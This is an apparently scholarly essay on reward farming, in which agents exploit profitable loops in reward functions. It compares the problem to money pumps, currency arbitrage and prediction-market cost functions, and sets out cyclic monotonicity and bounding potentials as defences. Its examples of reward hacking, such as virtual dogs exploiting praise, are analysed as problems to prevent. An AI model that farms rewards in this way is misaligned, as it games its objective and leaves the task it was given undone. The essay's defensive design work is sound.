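Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the same idea to measure the distance between two reward functions. One of their methods starts by choosing any policy and calculating the value V(s) of each state under that policy. It then replaces each reward with the average of

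R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s)

over the possible next states. This is the advantage of the action relative to the chosen policy. After rescaling both results to the same size, the method measures how far apart they are.

This distance provably gives both an upper and a lower limit on how much an agent can lose, in the worst case, by optimizing one reward function instead of the other. EPIC, an earlier distance, gives neither limit, and in experiments the new distances could follow the worst-case loss much more closely. However, EPIC doesn't require the transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that each reward function has exactly one smallest standardized version when size is measured by any given weighted sum of squares.

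These distances don't count profitable loops, and an auditor needs the true reward function to judge a learned one against. A result of zero after standardization means that the learned reward function gives every policy the same return, which isn't proof that the function is safe.

For the same reason, a training penalty on the whole divergence-free part would be a poor defence, since it would shrink the rewards that define the task along with those that make loops rewarding. A better constraint would allow the total reward around a loop to be negative but not positive.

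Other researchers build path independence into the model. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, work with robots that imitate demonstrations by starting from a random action and correcting it in small steps. Their network learns a single number for each action in each state, called the energy, and derives the corrections from its slope. This makes the pattern of corrections conservative by construction, whereas an ordinary network of this kind can learn any pattern. They prove that this restriction can tighten the limits on the model's errors in unfamiliar situations, and it improved performance in such situations in their tests.

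However, this guarantee covers paths between actions within one state, not paths from state to state. If the demonstrator's choices fit the assumed model, the energy ranks the actions in a state correctly, but it leaves an unknown offset for each state. Ji and colleagues warn that this offset may change the optimal policy when an agent adds up rewards over many steps, so they subtract a baseline in each state to remove it.

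Researchers have also looked for path dependence in human preferences between responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) converts the share of people who prefer one response to another into a number that should equal the difference between the two responses' scores. In Christiano and colleagues' formula, this number is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each comparison gives 0.41, for a total of 1.22 around the cycle. Score differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so giving each response a single score cannot reproduce these preferences.

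A standard reward model cannot represent such a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead splits a preference function into a part that ranks the responses and a cyclic part, and shows that this split is unique under its assumptions. The paper's model for training language models keeps both parts.

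## Money pumps: how cyclic preferences can be exploited

A person, like a group, can have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have argued that such preferences are irrational because they leave the person open to exploitation. The usual illustration is the money pump, a series of trades in which the person willingly accepts each trade but ends up with their original item and less money. A money pump has the same structure as a profitable loop, but only part of the argument applies to reward functions.

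### Three job contracts

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) introduced the first example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it as a negotiation between a dean and a job candidate over three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because a higher rank outweighs a small difference in salary. But the candidate prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. The candidate starts with A, and the dean charges $1 for each change of contract. The candidate pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $3 less, so the dean can start again.

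Such preferences can arise from ordinary tastes. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But three lumps taste noticeably sweeter than one, and the drinker likes sweet coffee. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

In outline, the argument that cyclic preferences are irrational has five premises:

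1. Someone who prefers one option to another will pay at least a little to switch.
2. The candidate would still pay after learning in advance what the dean will offer.
3. Planning to refuse the trades and sticking to the plan is not a rational way out.
4. The contract that comes back at the end is the same option as the one the candidate gave up.
5. Preferences are irrational if they could force someone to pay for something they could have kept for free.

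Critics have challenged all five. For instance, the dean couldn't exploit a candidate who never paid for anything. Gustafsson replies that a real preference must have some margin, so there must be something the candidate cares about, not necessarily money, that they would give up to get the better option. If even the smallest coin is too much, the dean can ask the candidate to accept a small chance of having to pay it.

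### Traders who look ahead

The candidate might also see what the dean is doing. The money pump argument has to cover this case, because losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. But Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees the whole scheme can refuse to trade and need not "act as if he wore blinders".

The candidate can decide what to do by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last offer back to the first. At the last offer, the candidate would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A with 3 paid, while refusing it means keeping C with 1 paid. The candidate prefers C, so they would refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between A with nothing paid and C with 1 paid, and the candidate accepts. The trading stops after one swap, and the candidate has paid 1 for a contract they prefer to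 the original.

Rabinowicz (2000) had used this reasoning himself, but in *Money Pump with Foresight* he describes a pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean still makes exactly three offers, but now repeats any offer that the candidate refuses. The final result depends only on how many offers the candidate accepts:

| Offers accepted | Contract held | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 |
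| 1 | C | 1 |
| 2 | B | 2 |
| 3 | A | 3 |

Assuming the payments are too small to change any preference, the candidate prefers each row to the one above it. The candidate will therefore accept the last offer, whatever has happened before. Knowing this, the candidate also accepts the second offer, because accepting leads to one more swap in total than refusing, which is an improvement. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, so the candidate accepts all three and ends up in the last row, even though the first row is better. Refusing an offer no longer helps, because it only delays the next swap.

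One weakness of backward induction is that it requires the candidate to expect to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, points out that a candidate who has already refused an offer they should have accepted may reasonably lose confidence in their later choices. Without that confidence, the candidate has no grounds for the prediction that the pump relies on.

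Dougherty's own version avoids predictions. The trader owns one unit of each good and receives three separate offers: to swap A plus a payment for C, C for B, and B for A. The trader prefers to accept each offer, whatever they do about the other two. Accepting all three leaves them with the same goods and less money. This works only if the trader's preferences between single units stay the same however many units they own. It also doesn't apply to options like the contracts, which nobody can hold all at once.

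Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) solved the problem differently in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for a payment of 1. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and after a second refusal, to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the negotiation. The candidate would accept C at the last step, so they would take B at the second to avoid ending up with C. The first choice is therefore between paying 1 to keep A and ending up with B, and the candidate pays. Refusing every offer would have kept A for free. Here the candidate doesn't have to trust their judgement after a mistake, because the rational choice at each step ends the negotiation.

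This pump contains no loop of trades, and the candidate loses money because they look ahead. It is therefore a poor model of reward farming, though it is a stronger argument about rationality.

### Plans, and what counts as the same option

Edward McClennen argued that the candidate could decide to keep A and then stick to that decision, which he called resolute choice. This stops the pumps, but *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six accounts of how resolute choice might work and rejects them all as defences of cyclic preferences. If the candidate sticks to the plan while preferring to abandon it, they choose against their own preferences. If making the plan changes their preferences, they escape only by giving up the cycle, which suggests that the cycle was the problem. If making the plan removes the later options, the candidate faces a different decision from the one the dean set up.

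Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resoluteness, which he regards as a form of self-control that is useful but not rationally required. For the same reason, he denies that being pumped proves someone irrational. Suppose a wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y, and they share their property. A trader can sell the wife y for x, the husband z for y, and the wife x for z, charging each time. The couple loses money although neither of them has cyclic preferences. In Rabinowicz's view, one person making decisions at different times can be in much the same position.

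Gustafsson answers a similar defence by saying that people who want different things may fail to coordinate, but the candidate wants the same things throughout. I see no way for either side to settle this by pointing to the size of the loss, because they disagree about whether rationality applies to single choices or to whole sequences of them.

Another escape is to deny that the candidate ever returns to the same option. Paying to get A back may be worse than having kept A all along, and so may not be worth doing. Such distinctions are sometimes reasonable. For example, a traveller might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. If staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering, then it is a different option in each comparison and there is no cycle.

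But if any difference in history counted, no choices could be inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He argues that a lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost, so it shouldn't affect what the candidate does next.

### Exploitable cycles in grocery bills

Economists can look for such cycles in what people buy. A shopper who buys one basket when another would have cost less reveals a strict preference for the first, but if both cost the same, the purchase reveals only that the shopper likes the first at least as much. Under Afriat's theorem (1967), a finite set of purchases fits some utility function in which more is better exactly when these revealed preferences contain no cycle with at least one strict preference. Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

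For example, suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a shopper buys two apples and four loaves for $10. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four apples and two loaves, again for $10. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost $8. No utility function of this kind fits both purchases. A trader could buy each basket in the week when it costs $8 and sell it to the shopper in the week when they pay $10 for it, making $4 in all.

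Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn this profit into an index. Let xₖ be the basket bought at prices pₖ, and let the basket after the last one in the cycle be the first again. The money pump index is

Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ

The numerator is the trader's profit, and the denominator is what the shopper spent. In the example, the index is 4/20, or 20%.

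They calculated the index for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest between June 1991 and June 1993. Of these, 396 violated the axiom at least once. But the violations were mostly small, with an average index of about 6%. For a household with the average monthly food bill of $213, that is about $12.80. The index was higher for households that were older, poorer, less educated or smaller.

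The recorded prices left out coupon discounts, so some violations might not be real. Echenique and colleagues tested whether such errors could explain the violations and found none large enough to rule that out. However, the test tends to miss real violations and assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to the household at every purchase, so it doesn't show that the households had consistent preferences. Simulated shoppers who spent the same budgets at random violated the axiom in only three or four of the 494 cases, so even finding no violations would have been weak evidence of rationality.

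Checking whether any revealed preference violations exist is fast, but measuring all of them is not. With purchases grouped into 26 four-week periods, there are more than 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, and Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, showed that calculating the mean or median money pump index is computationally hard.

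Afriat's index measures a cycle's severity by how much wasted spending we must tolerate before the cycle breaks at its weakest link. Echenique and colleagues show that this can make a serious violation look negligible. In one version of their example, a shopper makes three purchases for $0.10, $0.10 and $1. The next basket in the cycle would have cost the same $0.10 in the first two cases, but only $0.01 in the third. Because the first two purchases waste nothing, even the slightest tolerance breaks the cycle, and Afriat's index rates the violation as negligible. Yet a trader could extract $0.99 of the $1.20 spent, or about 83%. An agent collecting reward also benefits from the total, even if some of the individual rewards are small.

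### The agent runs the pump

In reward farming, the reward function takes the place of the exploited trader, and the agent is the exploiter:

| Money pump | Reward farming |
|---|---|
| Trader who pays | Reward function |
| Exploiter who proposes the trades | Agent that chooses the actions |
| Good the trader holds | Current state |
| Payment for a swap | Reward for a transition |
| Trader's loss per round | Total reward around the loop |

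Let w(X, Y) be the most a trader would pay to swap X for Y. If the trader prefers X, w(X, Y) is minus the least compensation they would accept for the swap. If the trader values each good X at a fixed sum of money u(X), then w(X, Y) = u(Y) − u(X). These differences sum to zero around every loop, so nobody can money-pump the trader. An undiscounted potential-based reward has the same form, with u as the potential.

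Preferences based on a score for each outcome can't be cyclic, because a cycle would require an outcome to score higher than itself. If an agent gets a single reward at the end, equal to the score of its final outcome, going round a loop first adds nothing. But if each transition has its own reward, the rewards around a loop need not sum to zero, even if they come from a score. For example, an agent might receive a state's full score every time it enters that state. It is then like an exploiter who repeatedly sells the trader the same good and gets it back for free in between.

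Reward functions can have profitable loops even when the signs of their rewards imply no cycle of preferences. In the ring of four states, the agent earns 2 for each of the moves 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4, and loses 1 for 4→1. The signs of these rewards give a consistent ranking, with state 4 best and state 1 worst. The loop is still profitable because the agent gains 6 moving from state 1 to state 4 and loses only 1 moving back. Similarly, a trader who pays 2 for each move up and accepts 1 for the move back loses 5 per round, despite having consistent preferences.

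The test therefore has to add up the payments, as cyclic monotonicity does, and not just look for cyclic preferences. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes a related distinction in economics, matching two notions of the money pump to two notions of utility maximization.

Applied to a reward function, the money pump argument doesn't need premises about rationality. A human trader might notice the scheme or resolve to stop, but a fixed reward function gives the same reward for the same transition however often the agent repeats it, and it has no budget to exhaust. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that even the improved arguments assume that only the remaining options matter, not how the trader reached them. That assumption is debatable for people, but it is true by definition for a reward of the form R(s, a, s') unless the designer includes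 the history in the state.

Adding history to the state helps only if the reward depends on that history. A step counter makes every state formally new, much as "A, having paid for it" is formally different from A, but it doesn't change the rewards. A penalty for repeated visits, like the one in *PokeRL*, does change them. The designer can also remove the problem by correcting the reward function after noticing the loop, much as a candidate can revise their preferences.

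People who give rewards by hand don't always defend themselves against exploitation as a human trader could. The trainers of the virtual dogs kept praising a dog even when they could see it exploiting their praise. This may have been rational, since they meant the praise as communication.

Nor is every profitable loop a money pump. Someone who pays a guard for each round of a building is buying the rounds.

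Gustafsson asks only whether the preferences are rational, so he considers it irrelevant whether anyone is likely to encounter a money pump. The likelihood matters a great deal to someone designing a reward function, and reinforcement learning raises it because training searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

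## Arbitrage-free prices and market makers

A money pump works only on someone with inconsistent preferences. Traders can also profit from a loop when everyone they deal with has consistent preferences, if the prices different people offer are inconsistent with each other. Arbitrage is a set of trades that yields a profit without risk or outlay, and the prices that rule it out are potentials.

### A triangle of currencies

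Suppose a dollar buys 0.9 euros, a euro buys 0.9 Swiss francs and a franc buys 1.25 dollars. A trader who starts with $1,000 gets 900 euros, then 810 francs, then $1,012.50. The three rates multiply to 1.0125, a gain of 1.25% per round. By reinvesting the proceeds, the trader can double the money in 56 rounds.

Exchange rates multiply around a loop and rewards add, but taking logarithms turns the product of the rates into a sum. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is −0.10536 and that of 1.25 is 0.22314. The triangle has two trades at 0.9 and one at 1.25, so its logarithms sum to 0.01242. If the state is the currency the trader holds and the reward for a trade is the logarithm of its rate, the triangle is a profitable loop. The Bellman–Ford algorithm can therefore search a table of exchange rates for arbitrage.

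The profit disappears if a franc buys 1/0.81 ≈ 1.2346 dollars instead of 1.25. All the rates then follow from three prices: $1 for a dollar, $1.1111 for a euro and $1.2346 for a franc. If P(X) is the price of currency X, one unit of X buys P(X)/P(Y) units of Y. The logarithm of this rate is ln P(X) − ln P(Y), which equals the potential difference Φ(Y) − Φ(X) when Φ = −ln P.

Ellerman (1990), in *An Arbitrage Interpretation of Classical Optimization*, restates a general theorem from his earlier paper *Arbitrage Theory* (1984). If trading is free and traders can reverse every trade at the reciprocal rate, three conditions are equivalent:

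1. Every rate is the ratio of two prices.
2. All routes from one currency to another give the same overall rate.
3. The rates around every loop multiply to 1.

The first condition implies the other two because the prices of the currencies along the way cancel. To show that the third implies the first, we set the price of a dollar at 1 and price every other currency at the number of dollars it fetches by any route. The choice of route doesn't matter, because going out by one route and back by another makes a loop, whose rates multiply to 1. The proof that conservative rewards are potential-based used the same construction.

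Ellerman credits the arbitrage condition to the economist Cournot, who published it in 1838. Its additive version is Kirchhoff's voltage law of 1847, under which the voltages around any loop of an electrical circuit sum to zero. *Exchange Rates and the Matrix-Tree Theorem* (1994) calls the ratio of prices a "potential quotient".

The theorem requires the rates around a loop to multiply to exactly 1 because traders can go around it in either direction. If the rates multiplied to 0.99, a trader could reverse the loop and gain about 1% per round. Agents can seldom reverse a loop, so a loop that loses reward is harmless, and requiring the rewards around every loop to sum to zero is stricter than necessary.

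### What a fee changes

If each trade costs 1%, going round the triangle in the direction that is profitable without fees multiplies the trader's money by 1.0125 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.982, a loss of about 1.8%. Going the other way multiplies it by 0.99³/1.0125 ≈ 0.958, a loss of about 4.2%.

Neither direction is profitable, but the rates are no longer ratios of prices. Even swapping dollars for euros and back leaves the trader with 0.99², or about 98%, of the money. With trading costs, the absence of arbitrage means only that the rates around every loop multiply to at most 1, so their logarithms sum to at most zero.

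Prices can still prove that no loop is profitable. Value a euro at $1.11 and a franc at $1.24, and compare what a trader gives up with what the trader gets after the fee:

| Trade | Value given up | Value received |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar to euros | $1.00 | $0.989 |
| Euro to francs | $1.11 | $1.105 |
| Franc to dollars | $1.24 | $1.238 |
| Euro to dollars | $1.11 | $1.10 |
| Franc to euros | $1.24 | $1.221 |
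| Dollar to francs | $1.00 | $0.982 |

Every trade loses value at these prices, so no sequence of trades that returns to its starting currency can make a gain. Valuing the euro at $1.115 and the franc at $1.245 would work equally well. In the terms used for rewards, −ln P is now a bounding potential, which means that its change on every transition is at least as large as the reward.

A fee of about 0.41% per trade would have removed the profit. In logarithms, this fee is 0.00414, which is the average gain per trade around the triangle and the value Karp's formula gives. Like a per-step penalty, the fee also falls on people with a good reason to trade.

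In real currency markets, traders pay this cost through the gap between the bid price, at which they can sell, and the higher ask price, at which they can buy. Fenn, Howison and colleagues (2008), in *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market*, analysed second-by-second prices from HSBC. During four weeks in October 2005, the product of the exchange rates around the triangle of euros, dollars and Swiss francs was typically between 0.9999 and 1. It rose above 1 a total of 10,018 times, counting both directions around the triangle. About 60% of these arbitrage opportunities lasted a second or less, and 95% five seconds or less. In 94% of cases, the potential profit was under one basis point, or $100 on a trade of $1 million.

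Such profits are hard to collect. If one of the three prices moves before the trader completes the loop, undoing the other trades typically costs 1.5 to 2 basis points, which is more than most of these loops would earn. Each price also applies only to a limited amount of currency. In one example from Fenn and colleagues, the rates multiply to about 1.000116, but if only 10 million euros are available on the first trade, the profit can't exceed 1,159 euros.

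Earlier studies had found arbitrage opportunities that lasted many minutes, or even more than two hours. Fenn and colleagues blame these long durations on the studies' use of indicative quotes, which give only a rough price for a trade. An auditor who searches a rough model of an agent's environment could make the same mistake and find loops that the agent can't complete.

### A market maker with a potential

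Currency prices come from many traders, but a designer can also set prices with a rule written in advance. An automated market maker is a program that always offers to buy and sell bets at prices it calculates. For example, it might trade a Yes share that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and a No share that pays $1 if it doesn't.

Let q be the list of how many shares of each kind the program has sold so far. A trade that changes q to q' costs the trader C(q') − C(q), where C is the cost function. If the result is negative, the trader receives money. This pricing rule is the closest counterpart in economics to a potential-based reward, with q as the state. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013) describe C as a potential function in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*.

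The best-known example is the logarithmic rule of Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. With two outcomes, its cost function is

C(q) = b ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of Yes and No shares sold, and b controls how slowly prices change. With b = 100, C is 69.31 before any sales and 97.41 after the sale of 50 Yes shares. The shares therefore cost $28.09, and if nobody else has traded in the meantime, the buyer can sell them back for $28.09. Splitting up the purchase makes no difference either:

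| Way to acquire 50 Yes shares | Payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | $28.09 | $28.09 |
| 25 shares, then 25 more | $13.28 + $14.81 | $28.09 |
| 50 Yes and 50 No, then sell the 50 No | $50.00 − $21.91 | $28.09 |

A cruder rule would price the whole order at the current price per share. At the starting price of $0.50, 50 Yes shares would cost $25. The purchase would raise the price to about $0.62, and the trader could then sell all 50 shares back for $31.12. The sale would return the price to $0.50, so the trader could repeat the loop, and the program would lose $6.12 each time. Each payment looks reasonable by itself, like the ring's bonus for each step forward.

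Under the logarithmic rule, the program can still lose money to people who predict correctly, but only up to a limit. If it rains, the buyer of 50 Yes shares collects $50 and the program loses $21.91. A buyer of 500 Yes shares would pay $431.36 and collect $500, so the program would lose $68.64. However many shares people buy, the loss stays below 100 ln 2, or about $69.31.

Hanson presents the same scheme as payments for forecasts. Anyone can replace the current probability r of rain with a new one, r'. If it rains, that person receives 100 ln(r'/r) dollars, which is negative if they lowered the probability. Suppose the forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and then to 0.9, and it rains. The three payments are $47.00, −$28.77 and $40.55, which add up to $58.78, the same as the payment for a single change from 0.5 to 0.9. The total the sponsor pays depends only on the first and last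 forecasts, however many changes people make in between.

These payments encourage accurate forecasts because the final potential depends on the last forecast and the weather, instead of being reset to zero. It isn't reset in the progress rewards of Chen and colleagues either.

### Which requirements lead to this form

Abernethy and colleagues start from the properties a market maker should have and derive its pricing rule. One property is path independence, which means that the cost of a set of shares doesn't depend on how a trader splits up the purchase. This is enough to produce a cost function. Let C(q) be the cost of buying a set of shares q when the market opens. Buying q and then r must cost the same as buying both together, so r must cost C(q + r) − C(q) once the market maker has sold q.

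Path independence prevents traders from profiting by buying shares and selling them back, but it doesn't prevent every sure profit. Suppose the program always charges $0.40 for any share, so that C is 0.4 times the number sold. A trader can buy one Yes and one No share for $0.80 and is certain to collect $1. A million such pairs would cost the program $200,000. The trader never returns to an earlier state, and the potential changes without limit. Potential-based rewards need potentials that are bounded and have suitable values at exits for a similar reason.

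Abernethy and colleagues therefore add four conditions:

- The cost function is smooth, so there is always a definite price for a tiny purchase.
- Buying a set of shares never lowers its price.
- No purchase guarantees a profit whatever the outcome.
- Traders can bring prices as close as they like to their own estimates of what the shares will pay on average.

They prove that these conditions require C to be convex, which means it never curves downwards. The conditions also determine which prices traders can reach. For bets on rain, the two prices must behave like probabilities, so neither can be negative and they must sum to 1. The program that charges $0.40 per share violates the last two of the original conditions.

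The fourth condition is also needed to limit the program's loss. If some outcome's payments lie outside the range of prices that traders can reach, the possible loss is unlimited, because traders can keep buying underpriced shares. Under the logarithmic rule, prices can come arbitrarily close to certainty, and the loss with n outcomes is at most b ln n. With b = 100 and 100 outcomes, that is about $461.

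A larger b lets people trade more without moving the price much, but it increases the market maker's maximum loss. At b = 1,000, the 50 Yes shares cost $25.31 instead of $28.09, and the maximum loss rises to $693. Abernethy and colleagues prove that market makers with smooth cost functions of the type they study cannot avoid some trade-off of this kind.

The ban on guaranteed profits is less important. In a race with many horses and a separate bet on each pair, such as whether horse A will finish ahead of horse B, keeping all the prices consistent can be too hard to compute. Abernethy and colleagues show that the program can allow some inconsistent prices without raising the limit on its loss, provided it starts from consistent ones. Traders who push the prices out of line effectively pay for the sure profit that somebody else then makes by correcting them. In an earlier version, *An Optimization-Based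 Framework for Automated Market-Making*, Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) note that the same relaxation lets the program charge transaction fees and reduce each trade's effect on prices as trading grows.

The guarantee requires the same state to have the same potential every time. Yahoo's Predictalot, a play-money market for college basketball, had too many possible outcomes to calculate prices exactly, so it estimated them from random samples. A trader who asked twice could get two different prices for the same bet, and according to Abernethy and colleagues, traders can exploit such differences. A learned potential has the same weakness if the model scores the same image differently each time, because the rewards around a loop no longer cancel.

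A trader can also profit if the operator changes the cost function during trading. For example, a trader could buy 50 Yes shares for $26.56 at b = 200, then sell them for $28.09 if the operator switched to b = 100 and changed nothing else. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) covers markets that adapt to trading, but it still builds on the charge C(q + r) − C(q) and its bounded loss.

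### Prices under uncertainty

In the currency triangle, the trader knows every rate in advance. When future prices are uncertain, arbitrage means a strategy that costs nothing, can't lose and has some chance of a gain. The survey *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* explains the theorem of that name, which is essentially that a market has no arbitrage if and only if we can give every possible future a positive probability so that each asset's price today equals its average future price, discounted for interest. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $120 or $90, and there is no interest. Probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 give an average of $100, so there is no arbitrage. If the two future values were $120 and $105, no probabilities would work, and anyone could make a sure profit by borrowing $100 to buy the share. The theorem is exact for finitely many possible futures and trading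 dates. More general models need a stronger condition that also excludes profits traders can only approach in the limit. With trading costs, as *The fundamental theorem of asset pricing under proportional transaction costs* (2007) explains, it is enough that such probabilities exist for some artificial price between the bid and the ask.

These probabilities needn't match the real ones. If the share is equally likely to reach $120 or fall to $90, a buyer gains $5 on average. This isn't arbitrage, because the buyer may lose $10. But an agent that maximizes its expected return would take this bet at every opportunity. The absence of arbitrage is therefore too weak a requirement for a reward function under uncertainty, because it allows loops that gain reward on average but not every time.

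### Where the comparison fails

Path independence and a bounded total payout carry over to rewards. If all potentials lie between 0 and 10 and there is no discounting, an agent cannot collect more than 10 in shaping rewards, however long it runs, much as the market maker's loss is limited.

But inconsistencies in market prices also tend to disappear when traders exploit them, because buying raises the low price and selling reduces the high one. Competition among traders helps explain why most arbitrage opportunities in the currency data vanished within seconds. A fixed reward function doesn't change when an agent exploits it, so developers who rely on a structural guarantee need it to hold from the start.

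Time also matters more to an agent than to a currency trader, who can submit all three trades within milliseconds and carry on with other business. An agent can't work on its task while it goes round a loop, so it may do better to ignore a profitable loop, as in the ring at γ = 0.98.

Discounting also changes which payments cancel. Hanson's cost function does not depend on when people trade. Suppose the market maker lets a trader sell 50 Yes shares that the trader doesn't own, without a deposit. The trader receives $21.91 and, if nobody else trades, can buy the shares back for the same amount a year later. At 5% interest, the trader keeps about $1.10. An agent makes the same kind of gain when a designer leaves γ out of a potential-based reward.

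## Cyclic monotonicity: loops may cost but must not pay

To prevent reward farming, it is enough that the rewards around every loop sum to zero or less. Economists call this condition cyclic monotonicity, and it is weaker than requiring every sum to be exactly zero. For currency trades with fees, a suitable set of prices proved that no loop made a profit, and the same kind of proof works for rewards.

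### A potential that bounds the reward

Take the ring of four states with its faulty bonuses left in, and ignore the exit for now. The moves 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4 each earn 2. A lap used to be profitable because the move from 4 to 1 cost only 1. If that move costs 7 instead, a lap loses 1. Give the states potentials of 0, 2, 4 and 6:

| Move | Reward | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 (each) | 2 | 2 |
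| 4→1 | −7 | −6 |
| Whole lap | −1 | 0 |

No move's reward exceeds the change in potential, so this is a bounding potential. The reward function itself isn't conservative, because the rewards around the lap don't sum to zero.

In general, suppose a task has finitely many states, every action has one certain outcome and γ = 1. Let r(s, s') be the reward for moving from s to s', or the highest such reward if several actions lead there. Then no loop is profitable exactly when some potential satisfies

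r(s, s') ≤ Φ(s') − Φ(s)

on every transition.

One direction follows from adding up the inequality around a loop, since the potentials cancel and the loop's total reward is therefore at most zero.

For the other direction, suppose no loop is profitable, and let Φ(s) be the highest total reward on any path that ends in s, wherever it starts. A path with no moves has a total of 0. *Network Flow V* (Har-Peled, 2018) uses this construction with costs in place of rewards. A highest total exists because cutting a loop out of a path never lowers its total, so it is enough to compare the paths without repeated states, and there are only finitely many of those. *A Course in Combinatorial Optimization* (Schrijver, 2003) proves this step in detail.

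For any transition from s to s', the best path into s followed by this transition is a path into s' with total reward Φ(s) + r(s, s'). The best path into s' has at least this total, so Φ(s') ≥ Φ(s) + r(s, s'), which is the inequality we wanted.

In the ring, the best path into state 4 is 1→2→3→4, with a total of 6. The best path into state 1 is the empty one, with a total of 0, because returning from state 4 gives a total of at most 6 − 7 = −1. If the return move had a reward of −5 instead, each lap would add 1, so paths into state 1 could have totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no maximum.

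The potential isn't always unique. If state 1 has potential 0 and the penalty for returning to it from state 4 is 7, state 4 can have any potential from 6 to 7. If the penalty is exactly 6, the rewards around the loop sum to zero, so state 4's potential must be 6 and every reward must equal the change in potential. More generally, if no loop has a positive total reward and every transition lies on some loop that sums to zero, the reward function must be a difference in potential.

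The term "conservative" can be confusing here. *Fair Integral Network Flows* (2019), which credits the theorem to Gallai, follows common usage in graph theory and calls costs "conservative" if no loop has a negative total. This is the weaker condition, because loops may still have a positive cost.

### What the bound guarantees

Summing the inequality along any trajectory shows that the total reward is at most the final potential minus the starting one. If we restore the ring's exit, with its reward of 100, the goal's potential must be at least 106. An agent that starts in state 1 can therefore never collect more than 106, however long it runs, and each lap lowers its total reward by 1. The goal's potential doesn't have to be 0, because we use the potential only to prove this bound and don't add it to the reward.

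An auditor can check a proposed potential in one pass over the transitions. If the potential fails on some transition, another might still work, but if any loop has a positive total reward, no potential can work.

With infinitely many states, a potential limits reward farming only if it has an upper limit. If we add a step counter to the original ring, where each lap gains 5, no state ever recurs. A bounding potential therefore exists, but it has to rise by 5 every four steps forever, so it has no upper limit.

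If actions have random outcomes, the inequality only needs to hold on average, so the expected reward for each action must be at most the expected change in potential. By linear programming duality, such a potential exists exactly when no transition cycle, Guillot and Stauffer's generalization of a loop, has a positive expected total reward. For example, a fair bet satisfies the inequality when every state has the same potential, even though winning the bet is a loop with positive reward in the graph.

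### Room to describe a task

*Sink-Stable Sets of Digraphs* (2012) uses a handy consequence of the theorem. Subtracting the potential differences leaves the total of every loop unchanged, and the costs that remain are never negative. For rewards, this means that any function without profitable loops has the form

r(s, s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s) − c(s, s')

where the charge c is never negative. In the adjusted ring, c is 1 on the move from 4 to 1 and 0 on the other three.

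A developer could use this formula to build learned reward functions. One model would output Φ, another would output a nonnegative charge, and training would fit the combined reward to ratings or comparisons. Whatever the data, no loop would have a positive total reward at γ = 1.

Such a reward function can still describe a task, which a conservative one alone cannot. In the earlier example, the agent could reach state 4 through state 2 for a total reward of 3, or through state 3 for a total of 1. Potentials of 0 at the start and 3 at state 4, with a penalty of 2 on the route through state 3, reproduce these totals.

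This freedom has a drawback when the designer only wants to add guidance to an existing base reward. Unlike a potential-based shaping reward, a charge can change the optimal policies. Suppose the agent has to go back from state 4 to state 1 to fetch a key before it can use the exit. A shaping charge of 200 for that move would prevent laps, but it would also outweigh the prize of 100, so the agent would do better not to fetch the key.

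In a patrolling task, the designer would have to apply the condition to the shaping reward only.

### Biodiesel on a round trip

In June 2010 a trainload of biodiesel crossed the border between Ontario and Michigan 24 times in 13 days without unloading, according to LAist's *Biofuel-carrying train earns fraudulent carbon credits for crossing US-Canada border* (2013). The aim was to collect credits under an American programme that required oil companies to blend biofuel into their fuel or buy credits.

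Wolf Street's *The Biofuel Subsidy Scams* (2012) explains the scheme, drawing on an investigation by CBC News. Importing biodiesel generated credits, which the importer could sell separately from the fuel. Anyone who exported the fuel again had to give up, or "retire", credits, which should have made a round trip pointless. But Verdeo, the American partner of the Toronto company Bioversel, retired ethanol credits, which cost a fraction as much as biodiesel credits. The difference, less transport costs, was profit.

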